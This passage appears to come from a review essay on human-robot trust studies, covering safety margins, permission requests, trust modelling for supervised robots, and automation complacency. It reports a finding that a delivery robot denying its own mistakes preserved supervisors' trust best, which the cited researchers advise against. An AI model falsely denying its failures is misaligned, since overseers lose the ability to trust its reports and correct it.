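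Pandey and colleagues fitted ρ for 61 students in a simulated medical evacuation. Thirty stood by as a robot passed, and 31 played casualties it carried. The students fell into a few types, so engineers might be able to offer a small choice of margins instead of fitting one to every person. Perceived safety was higher when the robot behaved consistently. But the researchers calculated ρ afterwards and never used it to control the robot, so no student experienced a margin fitted to them.

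The person's role also affected perceived safety. The researchers had expected everyone to feel safer with repeated exposure, but the people the robot carried felt less safe. Familiarity with a cautious robot therefore does not always reassure people, especially if the ride is uncomfortable.

A robot sometimes has to enter a person's space to do its job. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) marked a comfort zone of about a metre around 20 seated participants and told them no robot should cross the line. A humanoid robot then either asked permission to cross or crossed without asking, and stopped half a metre away. Participants trusted it more when they had control over its decision. Explanations had no significant effect, perhaps partly because the robot that crossed without asking explained itself only afterwards.

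Asking permission is a form of caution that seems to work well when a person is doing a puzzle with one robot nearby, but answering the same question from 40 robots would burden a remote supervisor.

The simulation by McPherson and colleagues comes closest to testing the margin itself with remote supervisors. The supervisors' trust was not significantly higher with the fitted margin than with no margin.

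### What a failure costs and what caution earns

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) tracked supervisors' trust from one task to the next. Participants watched a simulated robot collect objects from grocery shelves. They could interrupt an attempt and steer the arm themselves, and the robot sometimes asked them to. The robot succeeded in 97% of attempts at easy objects and 75% of attempts at hard ones, where obstacles blocked the direct path.

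The researchers assumed that trust is either high or low, and used 33 people's behaviour to estimate how each event changes it. Supervisors interrupted 6% of attempts at hard objects when trust was high and 57% when it was low. The table gives the estimated chance that an event changes the level of trust, with its standard error in percentage points.

| Event | Easy object | Hard object |
|---|---|---|
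| A failure turns high trust into low trust | 71% (±19) | 33% (±7) |
| A success turns low trust into high trust | 0% (±9) | 64% (±27) |
| A request for help turns low trust into high trust | 0% (±34) | 13% (±17) |

Failure at an easy task damaged trust the most, and only success at a hard task had a good chance of repairing it. These estimates suggest that a robot would regain little trust by being careful where nobody expected trouble, even over a hundred uneventful trips down an empty aisle. Such trips might still prevent a loss of trust, since high trust persisted after every success. However, the estimates for low trust are very uncertain, and a request for help may well have no effect on trust.

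Mangalindan and colleagues then used the model to control the robot. One version asked for help with hard objects whenever the estimated probability of high trust was 0.73 or less, and the other never asked. Eighteen new participants tried both. The version that asked had a higher median score (84 against 69, *p* = 0.0007) and a higher average trust rating (50.7 against 44.9, *p* = 0.034).

About three in four of those requests were unnecessary, assuming the robot would have succeeded as often as before, yet participants trusted it more. The requests may have shown participants that the robot could judge which tasks were risky, or may have kept them from seeing some failures.

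The threshold of 0.73 follows from the scoring alone. A success earned 3 points and a failure lost 4, so an uninterrupted attempt at a hard object was worth 1.25 points on average. A request earned 1 point and an interruption earned nothing. Attempting the object was therefore better only if the supervisor would let at least 80% of attempts proceed, which in the model means a probability of high trust of about 0.73. The robot made requests to avoid interruptions, and the prospect of building trust seems to have had little influence on its choice. A different score for requests would have changed how often it made them.

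Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, applied the same kind of model to 16 people who could send a robot to deliver medicine or steer it themselves. Each successful delivery had a 21% chance of turning low trust into high, so three successes in a row would give about an even chance of recovery. After a failure, the chance of losing high trust ranged from 12% to 33%, depending on what the robot told the person. Denying a mistake preserved trust best, although the researchers advise against false denials.

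Low trust was reasonable in this experiment, because more trust would have lowered people's scores. A robot that succeeded 75% of the time earned an average of 12.5 points per delivery, while steering it by hand earned 30.

When participants with high trust chose to steer by hand, there was an 86% chance that their trust was low afterwards. Since the model infers trust from such choices, this may only mean that people who take control tend to keep doing so. But a supervisor who unnecessarily removes a box from a robot's path never sees that the robot would have avoided it, and so has no new reason to leave the robot alone next time.

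Robots that depend on people to answer their requests may also get less help after a frightening failure. In a 2019 experiment, reported in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, Morales, Carter and colleagues had 64 people watch a robot pack groceries. At one point, the robot failed to grip a cereal box and needed help. About 81% of participants helped when this was the first failure, compared with about 60% when the robot had already damaged groceries and either thrown something past them or swung its arm erratically.

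Researchers disagree on whether early or late failures do more harm. Akalin and colleagues had 27 people play a quiz game with a robot that was faulty at either the beginning or the end, and the timing made no difference to perceived safety. Morales and colleagues describe two earlier experiments by Desai and colleagues. In one, late errors lowered end-of-session trust ratings more than early errors did. In the other, which measured trust continuously, early unreliability lowered trust more overall. People answering a final questionnaire probably give extra weight to whatever happened last.

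### Whether supervisors watch less

A supervisor who trusts a machine may stop watching it closely, as Zahedi and colleagues assume in their model. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites a review that similarly describes automation complacency as a tendency to pay less attention to whatever a machine is handling.

A wider safety margin could lead to more crashes if it raises trust without making the robot any better at detecting obstacles. Suppose a robot misses 10 obstacles in 1,000 approaches with either margin. With a narrow margin, the supervisor watches 90% of the time, catches 9 of the 10 and makes 50 false-positive interventions. With a wide margin, the supervisor relaxes, watches 60% of the time, catches 6 and makes 10 false-positive interventions. Total interventions fall from 59 to 16, which could be mistaken for an improvement, but crashes rise from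 1 to 4. These numbers are invented to illustrate the danger and don't estimate its size.

None of the experiments described here varied a robot's margin and then measured how closely supervisors watched or how many real failures they missed. Such a test would need robots that miss obstacles equally often but keep different margins, and a failure that occurs after a long uneventful period. It would also need many participants, because a rare failure can surprise each person only once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed failures from 10% to 30%, researchers would need about 60 people per margin.

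Some indirect evidence suggests that people can rely too much on a machine. The aid in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* was right 87% of the time, and participants agreed with it in 71% of the cases where it was wrong. In *ReachVox* (2025), people planned a robot arm's movements in virtual reality. A display of where the arm could reach increased their trust and reduced mental demand and effort, but one participant warned that the added confidence "could lead to carelessness". Readers cannot tell from the published trust and workload scores whether that happened.

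The effect may depend on the kind of caution. A robot that leaves extra space when passing obstacles gives the supervisor fewer reasons to look at it. One that keeps sending unnecessary requests may hold the supervisor's attention, as false alarms did in the joystick experiment, leaving less attention for other machines.

### Which outcomes change together

The table compares results from studies that measured at least two relevant outcomes. "No clear change" means the researchers found no significant or reliable difference.

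| Study | What the researchers varied | Better | No clear change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mangalindan and colleagues (shelf task) | The robot asks for help when trust seems low | Trust, team score | | |
| *ReachVox* | A display shows the arm's reach | Trust, workload | | |
| *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* | An aid explains itself | Trust | Agreement with the aid | |
| Heron and Lau | The robot offers help and encouragement | Trust | Task accuracy | |
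| *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human-Robot Interaction* | The robot slows down instead of speeding up | | Workload | Apparent confidence |
| Dixon and colleagues | An alarm gives false alarms instead of misses | | Joystick task | Speed and accuracy of detection |

Self-reported outcomes tend to improve together. Akalin and colleagues found that perceived safety correlated with comfort, sense of control and trust. Part of this correlation may come from relying on self-reports, because a person who likes a robot may rate it highly on every question.

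In the shelf task, the robot changed its actions, supervisors interrupted it less, and both trust and performance improved. In the experiments on explanations and encouragement, the machine mainly changed how it communicated, and trust rose without a clear change in behaviour or accuracy. A wider margin also changes a robot's actions, but it can slow the work while making the robot easier to understand, so a higher trust rating would not show whether the team performs better.
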